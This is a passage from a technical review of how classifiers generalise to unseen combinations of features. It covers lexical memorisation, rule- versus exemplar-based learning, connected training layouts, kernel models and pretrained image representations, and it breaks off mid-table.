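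Levy and colleagues called the shortcut *lexical memorisation*. If the training data contains many correct pairs that end in "animal", a classifier can learn to accept anything paired with "animal". To prevent this, they divided the vocabulary in two and kept only pairs whose words both fell on the same side, which removed about half of each dataset. Still, on four of the five datasets, classifiers given only the second word came within 0.05 of the best trained method. Without being able to recognise particular words, they could still recognise words that look like names of categories.

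Levy and colleagues also recombined the words from correct test pairs into mismatched pairs, such as "banana" and "animal". Across all the methods and datasets, the classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted correct pairs.

The mathematics explains why. Many of the methods represent each word as a list of numbers, a vector, and place the two vectors side by side. A linear classifier then compares a new pair (*x*, *y*) with a training pair (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) by computing

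*x* · *x*ₛ + *y* · *y*ₛ,

where the dot is a standard measure of how similar two vectors are. The first term compares the two first words and the second term compares the two second words. Nothing compares *x* with *y*, so the classifier has no way of telling whether "banana" and "animal" belong together.

This classifier is additive, since each word contributes to the score separately. An additive rule is correct for the support messages, but it is the shortcut for word pairs, because their label depends on how the two words relate. Which baseline is suitable therefore depends on the rule the classifier is supposed to learn.

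Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, accepted that lexical memorisation happens but objected to the lexical split as the main test. They argued that, in practice, a system has usually already seen one or both words in a new pair. Knowing that "animal" is often a category is then useful, but a system can't use that knowledge in a test with only unfamiliar words.

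Shwartz and colleagues' best system, which combined information about each word with phrases that link the two words in Wikipedia, had an F1 score of 0.90 on the random split and 0.70 on the lexical one. The version that used only the linking phrases fell from 0.76 to 0.66. They attributed the drop in their system to over-generalisation. With the lexical split, it learned to rely on the very general pattern "X is Y", which also fits sentences such as "chocolate is a big problem". The lexical split also reduced the training data from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, which may account for part of the drop.

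Shwartz and colleagues also gave the validation set its own vocabulary, so that memorisation would not raise a model's score on it. Levy and colleagues had taken their validation set from the training side.

*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016), a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated from 0 to 10, comes with both a random and a lexical split. The random split has 1,831 training pairs and 655 test pairs, and the lexical split has 1,133 and 269. The results support both sides of the dispute. People rated "plant" as a kind of "animal" at 0.13, but two trained models predicted 6.95 and 7.39, apparently because "animal" usually comes second in highly rated pairs. On the lexical split, nearly all models of the simpler of two types failed to beat a similarity score that needs no training. However, the lexical test set also has a larger share of verbs, 26% against 17%, so the two test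 sets differ in more than whether their words are new.

Shwartz and colleagues are right that the lexical split is unrealistic for many uses, and it also reduces coverage. The random split is still not a good test of whether a system understands the relation, because a single word can predict most of the labels. Mismatched pairs made from words that occur in training would test this better. They keep coverage and make the second word useless for predicting the label, much as the revised hold-out does for deadline pressure.

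### Partial exposure

A classifier that relies on resemblance to neighbouring contexts is harder to detect than one that relies on a single slot, because it can use every slot at once. Psychologists who study category learning distinguish *rule-based* learners, who use as few properties as they need, from *exemplar-based* learners, who compare a new item with remembered examples on all its properties.

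Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned this distinction into a test for machine learning. Each object has a colour and a shape, and the colour alone decides whether it is a "dax" or a "fep". The test object is always a green circle, which is a dax, while the training data varies.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
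|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on which property the learner prefers | depends on which property the learner prefers |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | dax | undecided |

Coverage fails in the zero-shot condition because circles are new, but it holds in partial exposure, where three of the four contexts are in training. A rule-based learner can infer from the purple diamond that shape doesn't matter, because feps come in both shapes. The green circle still resembles the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape, so an exemplar-based learner has no basis for preferring either label.

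The measure is accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy in the partial-exposure condition. It is zero for a rule-based learner. A learner that cannot recognise green would fail in both conditions, and the subtraction keeps that failure from being counted as exemplar-based behaviour.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths first checked the measure on models whose behaviour they already knew. A linear model showed no difference between the two conditions. A difference appeared when they gave it an extra input equal to the product of the two properties, and disappeared when they also penalised the model for using many inputs. A model that classifies by similarity to training examples showed a large difference. Small neural networks showed an intermediate one.

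A further experiment used film reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the label and the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant property. A small network trained only on reviews without "film" classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly. With partial exposure, where "film" occurred in training only in reviews of the opposite sentiment to the held-out ones, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

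The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether a network could classify blond men as male when it had seen no blond men in training. It was right 60% of the time when the training data included blond women, and 75% when it didn't. Extra training contexts can therefore lower accuracy on a held-out one, even when they supply a missing value, in this case blond hair. The researchers also reported that the correlation between the label and the irrelevant property could not explain the results, since other training sets with the same correlation lowered accuracy much less.

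### Learning in training and from a prompt

A language model can learn from examples through training, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves), or from examples in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used partial exposure to compare the two in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

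The first experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial items with two properties. When the three training combinations were in the training data, the transformers followed the rule completely on the fourth combination. When the same kind of examples appeared only in the prompt, the transformers split their choices equally between the two labels that an exemplar-based learner would consider. If they had been guessing at random, they would also have picked a third label that had examples in the prompts.

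By contrast, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based when prompts described objects by colour and shape and gave them nonsense names. It relied more on whichever property predicted the name than it did when both predicted it equally well. A model with 7 billion parameters showed less of this tendency, and one with 1 billion showed almost none.

Chan and colleagues suggested that large models learn to look for rules in a prompt because ordinary language contains many simple rules. In support, they trained a small transformer on prompts that could be answered only with a rule, and it then followed rules in new prompts. This shows that training data can have such an effect, but not that language had this effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, which also differed from the small transformers in size and in many other ways.

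The results also limit what we can conclude about neural networks in general. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on reviews and photographs tended to classify by resemblance, while the small transformers trained on artificial items followed a rule. The data and the type of network both differed, so either could explain the different results.

Later studies have examined related questions without repeating the partial-exposure test. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested three models that accept both images and text, using cue conflict and two similar tasks. On average the models preferred shape to colour, usually more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. With descriptions, they tended to prefer whichever property came first. The tasks measure which property a model prefers,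 but not whether it would follow a rule once the examples supported one. The order effect suggests that varying the order in which the text mentions the slots would be a useful control for a context split given in a prompt.

In other comparisons, neither training nor prompting is better overall. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models can generalise surprisingly narrowly from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and that examples in the prompt work better in some cases. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting in most models when the test came from the same artificial language as the examples. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) comes closest to a context split. The transformers it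 tested could handle new combinations of familiar mathematical functions from examples in a prompt, but only after suitable training.

### Reasons for a low score

A classifier that has memorised its training contexts will do badly on new ones, but so will many other classifiers. On the revised hold-out, the lookup table, the deadline rule, the severity rule and the vote of neighbours all score 50%. The results for individual contexts help to tell them apart. The deadline rule fails only at severities 0 and 3, and the severity rule only at severities 1 and 2. The lookup table and the vote of neighbours make the same two mistakes, so this test cannot distinguish them.

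A score far below the guessing rate is evidence against pure memorisation. A lookup table that has no stored answer and guesses at random between two labels should get about half of the cases right. The network that classified only 30.1% of the held-out film reviews correctly must have applied an association it learned in training between "film" and the opposite sentiment.

The labels may also be inconsistent. In California's purchase records, 47.6% of lines have text that also appears elsewhere with a different code, sometimes because the state kept only one of several valid codes. Gupta calculated that a classifier reading only the text could not score above 79.4% on these records. A score of 75% would therefore be close to the best possible, but a designer who didn't know the limit might call it a failure.

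Alternatively, the classifier may represent the slots well but combine them badly. The output layer, the last step of a neural network, turns an internal representation into a label. If that layer has adapted too closely to the training contexts, the label can be wrong even though the representation contains everything needed, as happened in part in an experiment with coloured shapes.

Finally, more than one rule may fit the training data. In both hold-outs for the support messages, an additive rule that counts severity 2 as three points instead of two also fits all twelve training contexts, but it wrongly classifies a message with severity 2 and no deadline pressure as urgent.

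## When the training contexts determine the answer for new ones

If two rules fit the same training contexts but disagree about a held-out one, the training labels alone cannot show which is right. Whether two such rules exist depends on which contexts are in training and what kind of rule one assumes. For additive rules with two slots, a designer can use an exact condition to check this by hand before training anything.

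### Filling in a grid

An additive rule for two slots has the form

score(*i*, *j*) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ,

where *a*ᵢ is the contribution of value *i* of the first slot and *b*ⱼ is the contribution of value *j* of the second. In the support data these are the severity and deadline scores. Suppose for now that the training data gives the exact score of each context and not just its label.

With two values per slot, any three of the four contexts fix the fourth. For example,

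score(2, 2) = score(2, 1) + score(1, 2) − score(1, 1),

because *a*₁ and *b*₁ cancel on the right-hand side. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, apply the same arithmetic to photographs of birds. Their training data has waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves one waterbird and one land background, which is the missing combination.

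In a larger grid, one can repeat this step. The table below has five training scores, and the four in bold follow from them.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 2 | **−4** |
| **Row 2** | **1** | 3 | −3 |
| **Row 3** | **3** | **5** | −1 |

If we set *a*₁ to 0, the first row gives *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 2. Since cell (2, 2) is 3, *a*₂ must be 1. Cell (2, 3) then gives *b*₃ = −4, and cell (3, 3) gives *a*₃ = 3. Every other score is a sum of two known numbers, such as 3 + 2 = 5 for cell (3, 2).

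Setting *a*₁ to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every *a* and subtracting 10 from every *b* would leave all nine scores unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the separate contributions without such a convention. The choice doesn't affect predictions for new contexts, which depend only on the sums of *a* and *b*.

### Connected layouts

To find which unseen scores the training data determines, we can draw a dot for each row value and each column value, and link a row to a column whenever the training data contains that context. The five training cells above form a single chain, from column 1 to row 1, column 2, row 2, column 3 and row 3. If links connect an unseen cell's row to its column, we get its score by alternately adding and subtracting the scores along the path. For cell (3, 1), this gives −1 − (−3) + 3 − 2 + 0 = 3.

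Removing cell (2, 2) from training still leaves a training cell in each row and column, so coverage holds, but the dots now fall into two separate groups: row 1 with columns 1 and 2, and rows 2 and 3 with column 3. Adding any nonzero number to *a*₂ and *a*₃ and subtracting it from *b*₃ leaves the four remaining training scores unchanged but changes all five unseen scores, so the training data does not determine any of them.

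An unseen score therefore follows from the training scores if and only if its row and column belong to the same group. A layout is *connected* if there is only one group, in which case all the scores follow. An *m* by *n* grid has *m* + *n* dots, and each link reduces the number of groups by at most one, so a connected layout needs at least *m* + *n* − 1 contexts. A 3 by 3 grid needs at least five, and the 4 by 4 support grid needs at least seven.

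Statisticians have long used this condition to plan experiments. *Algebraic solutions to the connectivity problem for m-way layouts* (Wynn, 2008) describes it as being able to "walk" from any row to any other by stepping on columns. *Introduction to the 'connected' package* (Wright) documents software that checks for it, with an example from cattle breeding. Two of the herds share no genotype with the other two, so the data cannot separate the effects of herd and genotype.

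A layout can also be only weakly connected. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) studies this problem for pairings such as workers with firms or students with teachers. If the training scores have independent errors of equal variance, a score computed from a chain of five cells has five times the error variance of a single cell. Extra contexts can reduce this error by adding shorter or alternative chains.

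Training contexts beyond the minimum also make it possible to test the additive rule. With exactly *m* + *n* − 1 connected contexts, the minimum, any scores will fit some additive rule perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule is additive. Each further context provides one check. The support split has twelve training contexts, five more than the minimum, so it provides five checks.

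### More than two slots

Wynn writes that the case of more than two slots "remains unsolved in some sense". Checking the slots two at a time is not enough. Wright gives an example with eight treatments on a field of four rows and four columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | A | B | E | F |
| **Row 2** | C | D | G | H |
| **Row 3** | H | F | A | C |
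| **Row 4** | G | E | B | D |

Rows and columns are connected, as are rows and treatments, and columns and treatments. But suppose we add 1 to the contributions of rows 1 and 4 and of columns 2 and 3. We can cancel the change in all 16 plots by subtracting 2 from the contributions of treatments B and E and 1 from those of A, D, F and G. The original and changed contributions fit the data equally well, but they give different predictions for some new combinations.

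We can still test this in general by writing each context as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every value of every slot. The training contexts determine a new context's score if its list is a weighted sum of theirs. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of such contexts the discrete affine hull. With *s* slots of *d* values each, the hull needs at least *s*(*d* − 1) + 1 training contexts to cover the whole grid, which is 10 of the 64 contexts in the three-slot version of the support data.

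The strict three-slot hold-out, which trains only on the 24 contexts whose scores are all different, passes this test. For any two values of one slot, the training set contains two contexts that are identical except for those values, so the data shows how much the change matters. A classifier can therefore learn an additive rule from this split, even though every pair of values in the four test contexts is new.

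### Labels instead of scores

A class label carries less information than a score. The label "urgent" only means that *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ is above some threshold, so the training data gives inequalities instead of equations.

If the rule is additive, the training labels in the original support hold-out determine the answers for three of the four test contexts. With deadline pressure 2, severity 1 is urgent and severity 0 is not, so severity 1 must contribute more than severity 0. Since severity 1 with deadline pressure 1 is not urgent, severity 0 with deadline pressure 1 cannot be urgent either. Similar arguments determine the answers for severity 1 with deadline pressure 3 and severity 3 with deadline pressure 2. Only severity 2 with no deadline pressure remains undetermined, because of the rival rule that counts severity 2 as three points.

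The revised hold-out, on which each simple shortcut got only half of the contexts right, is worse in this respect because, for each of its four test contexts, some additive rule fits all twelve training labels but gets that context wrong. If the designer also assumes that a higher severity or deadline score never makes a message less urgent, the training labels settle severity 1 with deadline pressure 3 and severity 3 with deadline pressure 1, but the other two test labels remain open. With exact scores instead of labels, the same twelve training contexts would determine the answers for all four test contexts.

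A classifier can still get all four right, for instance if it is biased towards rules in which each extra point counts the same, or if the wording of the messages helps. But a classifier that scores 50% on this hold-out could have learnt a valid additive rule other than the intended one. Test contexts beside the boundary are useful for exposing shortcuts, but their answers are also the least likely to be determined by the training labels.

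### Exclusive-or and other interactions

An *interaction* is a combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| First input | Second input | In training? | Correct answer | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
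| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 2 |

The three training cells are connected, and an additive rule fits them perfectly. For the fourth cell, the rule predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The correct answer is 0, so a guess of either 0 or 1 would be closer. Turning the scores into labels doesn't help, since any sensible cut-off puts 2 in the same class as 1. Adding the fourth cell to the training data would reveal the problem, but would leave no unseen combination to test.

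Interactions are manageable if one knows their form. If the score is a product, *x*ᵢ × *y*ⱼ, with no zeros, one can fill in the grid by multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting. *Rank One Completion for Higher Order Tensors* (2026) proves that such a table has a unique completion if and only if the layout is connected, and *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) shows that the smallest sufficient layouts are again those that removing any link would disconnect. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) notes that one observation in every row and column is not enough, because, as in the additive case, a layout can cover every row and column without being connected.

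*Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) studies a mixture of the two, in which the score is *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *βa*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. If *β* is known and nonzero, multiplying the score by *β* and adding 1 gives the product (1 + *βa*ᵢ)(1 + *βb*ⱼ), so connection is enough here too, as long as neither factor is zero. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows more flexible interactions but must also assume a form for them. It is meant for problems such as predicting the effect of drug combinations from data on single drugs.

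The training cells don't determine which rule combines the two factors, so the prediction for the missing cell depends on the rule we assume. If three cells of a 2 by 2 table are 2, 3 and 4, with the 2 diagonally opposite the missing cell, an additive rule gives 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 and a product rule gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The product rule also solves exclusive-or if we write 1 for equal inputs and −1 for unequal ones, since (−1) × (−1) / 1 = 1, but a learner that assumes this rule would get ordinary addition wrong.

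### When ordinary training misses the answer

A connected layout ensures only that a learner that assumes an additive rule has the information it needs, and other learners may not use that information. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved that models made of a separate function for each feature can extrapolate to new combinations under a condition on how the features vary together. Mahajan and colleagues describe this condition as a connected layout when each slot has a finite list of values. Dong and Ma also note that even a two-layer neural network has no such guarantee without further assumptions.

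Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four clouds of points in a plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). A classifier has to identify which cloud a point comes from, but training leaves out the last one. The best classifier for the three training clouds assigns each point in the bottom left quarter of the plane to one of the two neighbouring clouds, so it gets one coordinate of the centre right and the other wrong. This is correct for the training data, in which the fourth cloud has a probability of zero.

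As a remedy, they first train a classifier that scores each combination as a sum of one term per attribute. Then they give every combination, including the missing ones, the same prior probability and recompute a correction for each from the training data. The method needs labels for both attributes during training.

To test it, they removed one group at a time from the training data of several standard datasets. NICO++ already lacked 23 of its groups. The figures below are worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst, averaged over the possible missing groups where there was a choice. Logit correction, an existing method, adjusts for how common each group is.

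| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | Logit correction | Additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird and background) | 4 | 43.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 4 | 39.0% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| NICO++ (object and setting) | 360 | 35.3% | 35.3% | 40.3% |

Ordinary training reached only 62.3% on Waterbirds even when no group was missing, so new combinations don't fully explain its weakness there. The recomputed correction is essential to the new method, which scored only 55.7% on Waterbirds without it. The gain on NICO++ was small and varied a lot between training runs. Real photographs may not closely follow an additive model, so these results support the method more than the assumption.

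### Models with fixed representations

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study models without a built-in additive rule. They use *kernel models*, which turn each input into a fixed internal representation and learn only how to weight its parts. Very wide neural networks behave almost like kernel models during training because their internal representations hardly change.

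The output of a kernel model is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many slot values they share. With two slots there are three possible similarities, *k*₀, *k*₁ and *k*₂, for zero, one and two shared values. A held-out context never shares both values with a training context, so its similarity to each one is *k*₀, plus *k*₁ − *k*₀ if they share a value. The model is therefore additive on every held-out context, because the weighted sum is a constant plus one term for the first value and one for the second.

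This holds even if the model has fitted training data that no additive rule could fit. On a training context, the similarity *k*₂ adds a term for that exact combination. This term is a stored answer and does not help with any other combination.

With more slots, a held-out context can share pairs or larger groups of values with training contexts, and the model can learn a contribution for each group. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a group of slot values a conjunction, and they call a rule that adds up these contributions *conjunction-wise additive*. They prove that their kernel models can only follow rules of this kind on held-out contexts.

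| Task | What is new in the test | Within reach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the hidden values of two items | the pair of items | yes | the answer is a sum |
| Say which of two items ranks higher | the pair of items | yes | the answer depends on the difference between two ranks |
| Say whether two items belong to the same class | the pair of items | no | the answer is an interaction, as in exclusive-or |
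| Classify by one of two features, where a third slot says which | the pair of features | yes | the third slot occurs in training with every value of each feature |
| The same | the third slot's pairing with a feature | no | the pair that decides the answer is missing |

The last two rows show why it matters which pairs a three-slot split leaves in training. The task is the same in both, but only the milder hold-out lets the model use a contribution from a pair of values.

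### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

A model can fail on new combinations even when some setting of its weights would classify them correctly. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and ordinary training tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares. Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways in which this tendency leads to errors on new combinations.

They call the first a *memorisation leak*. Suppose a model has to add two numbers from −4 to 4 and trains only on the 17 of the 81 pairs that contain a 0. The smallest weights spread the credit for each training answer over the two single values and the exact combination. For a new pair, the part that went to the combination is missing, and the prediction is too close to zero. It equals the correct sum multiplied by

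*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*).

Here *p* is how many numbers occur in training with every partner, and *S* measures how strongly the representation encodes each single value. If the representation doesn't encode combinations at all, *S* is 1/2 and *m* is 1.

For *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, *m* is about 0.67, so the model would output 4 for 3 + 3. A classifier trained to detect whether the sum is at least 5 would get this pair wrong, despite having extracted the right rule. *m* rises to 0.86 with three numbers fully paired (45 training pairs) and to 0.91 with five (65 training pairs). The formula doesn't depend on whether the new numbers lie between the fully paired ones or beyond them.

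The second failure is *shortcut bias*. In the task where one slot specifies which of two features is relevant, each feature has six values in two categories. The hardest version holds out every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. This leaves 27 training cases for each setting of that slot. When the first feature is relevant, 18 of the 27 belong to category 1, and when the second is relevant, 18 belong to category 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right from the slot alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut is wrong on every test case. The kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on the test, depending on how strongly their representations encoded pairs of values. In an easier version, the shortcut works for only 9/16 of the training cases, and far more of the models generalised.

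Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ordinary deep networks on pairs and triples of images of digits and everyday objects. The networks showed both failures. Their sums for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, which came closer to 1 with more training combinations, and they did worse than chance on the hardest shortcut task. The results differed from the theory in one detail. With four fully paired numbers, the networks did worse on numbers outside the training range than on numbers within it. The deep networks were tested only on tasks that are solvable according to the theory, so these experiments do not show that deep networks cannot learn interactions. A network whose representations change during training can in principle escape the limit.

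### More combinations or more images

Uselis and colleagues directly tested how much the choice of combinations matters. In the *n* by *n* grids of their 2025 study, each value appears in *k* training combinations, and the training cells form a diagonal band that wraps around the edge. For *k* = 2, value *i* of the first property occurs with values *i* and *i* + 1 of the second, except that the last value of the first property occurs with the last and first values of the second.

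They first trained ResNet-50, an image network, from scratch. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, it was almost perfect on new images of familiar combinations, but its accuracy at naming digits was about 78% lower on new combinations of digit and colour. Accuracy usually fell far more for one property of a pair than for the other. In each dataset, it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one property.

More images of the same combinations did not close the gap. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, the researchers increased the training set from 7,500 images to 30,000, and for two datasets to 120,000, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This test is weaker evidence than it looks, because with *k* = 1 each colour occurs with only one shape. A network can therefore identify the colour from the shape, and more images of the same combinations would give it no evidence against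 doing so. But more images also failed to close the gap for photographs of real objects at *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, where the layout is connected.

Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on new ones. With 60,000 training images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A vision transformer, a different type of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. Using more values per property also helped, even with the same number of images.

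The researchers then looked at the networks' internal representations, and describe three phases:

- With less than about 10% of the combinations in training, even a classifier trained afterwards on all combinations could not read the two properties off the representation reliably.
- Between about 25% and 75%, it could, and the network's own accuracy on new combinations was 60 to 80%.
- Above 75%, the representation of each image was close to a sum of one vector for each property, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

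In the middle phase, the network contains information about both properties, but its output layer has learnt to use that information only for combinations seen in training. The additive structure and the accuracy improved together as *k* grew, so the experiment alone does not establish that one caused the other.

### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues also proved a theorem about why sums are useful. Suppose the representation of each combination is exactly *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ, where *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are vectors, and that these vectors are as independent of one another as possible. Then *k* = 2 combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that names both properties correctly in all *n*(*n* − 2) unseen combinations. (Their 2026 follow-up argues that such a structure is also necessary.)

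A vector is a list of numbers, so this is the grid problem again, with one additive table for each number. The layout therefore has to be connected, and two combinations per value do not ensure this. In the 4 by 4 layout on the left, every value occurs in two training cells, but the cells form two separate blocks.

| Two blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | Ring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
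| **1** | ✓ | ✓ | | | | **1** | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| **2** | ✓ | ✓ | | | | **2** | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| **3** | | | ✓ | ✓ | | **3** | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| **4** | | | ✓ | ✓ | | **4** | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Suppose the rows are red, blue, green and yellow, and the columns are circle, square, star and heart. In the two-block layout, red and blue shapes are always circles or squares, and green and yellow shapes are always stars or hearts. A classifier can learn to tell red from blue, but it can tell red from green by shape alone. Adding any nonzero vector *w* to *u*₁ and *u*₂ and subtracting it from *v*₁ and *v*₂ leaves all eight training combinations the same but changes all eight unseen ones. The theorem therefore fails for this layout, although the layout has eight training cells and a connected one needs only seven.

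The proof assumes the ring on the right, which the experiments also use, and the conclusion holds for that layout. The theorem does not state this condition, and the published algorithm only requires that each value occur in at least two combinations, which the two blocks satisfy. The proof also makes a small mistake in treating the ring's 2*n* equations as independent, when one follows from the others. An earlier step, which shifts the vectors for each property so that they add up to zero, supplies the missing equation. In the two-block layout, the same step still does not determine the answer for the unseen combinations.

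Two combinations per value are not always necessary, either. The 3 by 3 example is a ring with cell (3, 1) removed, so row 3 and column 1 have only one training cell each, but the training scores still determine all the others. Four is the smallest *n* for which a layout with *k* = 2 can break into separate blocks. The support split has three training contexts in every row and column of a 4 by 4 grid, so it cannot break into separate blocks, because two blocks would need at least six rows.

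### DINO and CLIP

In the last part of the study, Uselis and colleagues tested whether large pretrained models already represent images as sums. They used a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, two versions of DINO, which is trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP, which is trained on images with captions. They left these models unchanged and used only their representations.

In one test, they used a ring with *k* = 2 to calculate the vector for each value, then classified new combinations with these vectors. If the representations had been perfectly additive, every answer would have been right. No model achieved this, but on every dataset the best one exceeded 90% accuracy for some property. CLIP did best on colour, and the newer version of DINO did best on properties such as shape, size and orientation. On the photographs of real objects, all the models classified colours almost perfectly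 but shapes less accurately.

In the other test, they trained a *probe* on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's representation as input. The table gives the accuracy on new combinations for a dataset of 14 abstract shapes in 14 variants. The first number in each cell is for a linear probe and the second is for a small neural network.

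| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (labelled photographs) | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| DINO, large vision transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

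Across the datasets, the pretrained models did better than a network trained from scratch, but all of them still improved as the probe's training data covered more combinations. The smallest share in the table, 25% of a 14 by 14 grid, is 49 combinations, well above the 27 that a connected layout needs. If the representations were exact sums of sufficiently independent vectors, that would have been enough for the linear probe to name every new combination correctly. The neural probe did better than the linear one in most cases, particularly with DINO, so these models encode some information about the two properties in a non-additive form.

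## How few-shot accuracy depends on the choice of training contexts

Two small training sets of the same size can differ in how many contexts they contain, which contexts those are, and how many samples each context has. Experimenters usually vary the number of contexts or samples and keep the choice of contexts fixed. Uselis and colleagues always laid out their training combinations in the same ring, and Camposampiero and colleagues kept the held-out block in the same position. Such experiments can't show how much a score depends on which contexts were chosen.

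### Counting the choices

There are 1,820 ways to pick four training contexts from the 4 by 4 support grid. Only 24 of them include every value of both slots, because each context must add a new severity and a new deadline pressure. In a connected layout, the training scores determine all the others if the rule is additive. A connected layout needs at least seven contexts, and only 4,096 of the 11,440 sets of seven are connected.

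| Training contexts | Possible sets | Sets with coverage | Connected sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,820 | 24 (1%) | 0 |
| 5 | 4,368 | 432 (10%) | 0 |
| 6 | 8,008 | 2,248 (28%) | 0 |
| 7 | 11,440 | 5,776 (50%) | 4,096 (36%) |
| 8 | 12,870 | 9,066 (70%) | 8,424 (65%) |
| 9 | 11,440 | 9,696 (85%) | 9,552 (83%) |
| 10 | 8,008 | 7,480 (93%) | 7,464 (93%) |
| 12 | 1,820 | 1,812 (99.6%) | 1,812 (99.6%) |

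These counts are enough to make accuracy vary. Suppose a company picks seven contexts at random and a learner fits an additive rule to their exact scores. The learner is right about every unseen context whose score follows from the training scores, and it guesses the rest, with a 50% chance of being right on each.

| Outcome of the random choice | Share of sets | Unseen contexts determined (of 9) | Expected accuracy on unseen contexts |
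|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 36% | 9 | 100% |
| One value missing, the rest connected | 43% | 5 | 78% |
| Anything else | 21% | 0 to 3 | 50% to 67% |

The average is 82%, but an individual choice of training contexts can be far from it. One of the worst choices pairs each of severities 0, 1 and 2 with both deadline pressures 0 and 1, and adds severity 3 with deadline pressure 2. Those seven contexts determine none of the other nine.

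With twelve training contexts, almost every choice is connected, so layout matters much less. The choice of contexts is therefore mainly a problem for small datasets. Real classifiers differ from this idealised learner, so measuring how much the choice affects them requires experiments.

### Two held-out pairs of coloured shapes

*Complexity Induction* trains a small image network on ten of the twelve combinations of three shapes and four colours. The network has one output per combination and is given no information that the labels "red-circle" and "red-triangle" share a word. With ordinary training, it correctly classified more than 99% of new images of the ten training combinations. It scored 0% on the two held-out combinations in every run, whichever pair was held out.

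This zero is poor evidence that the network failed to learn about colours and shapes. No training image had the label "red-circle", so training could only teach the network to avoid that output. The support classifier doesn't have this problem, because its held-out contexts have the same two possible labels as its training contexts.

Mixed labels give the missing outputs a training signal. An image of a red triangle counts mainly as "red-triangle", but also a little towards every class whose name shares a word with it. The weight is the number of letters in the shared word divided by the total number of letters in the distinct words of the two names. For "red-triangle" and "red-circle", this is 3 / (3 + 8 + 6), or about 0.18, before the weights are scaled to add to 1.

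With mixed labels, the network began to recognise held-out combinations, but very unreliably. Across 80 runs with different random starting weights, accuracy on a held-out combination ranged from below 10% to above 90%. Average accuracy also depended heavily on which combination was held out (see the "mixed labels throughout" column).

| Held-out combination | Mixed labels throughout | New output layer after ordinary training | New output layer after structured false labels | New output layer after random false labels |
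|---|---|---|---|---|
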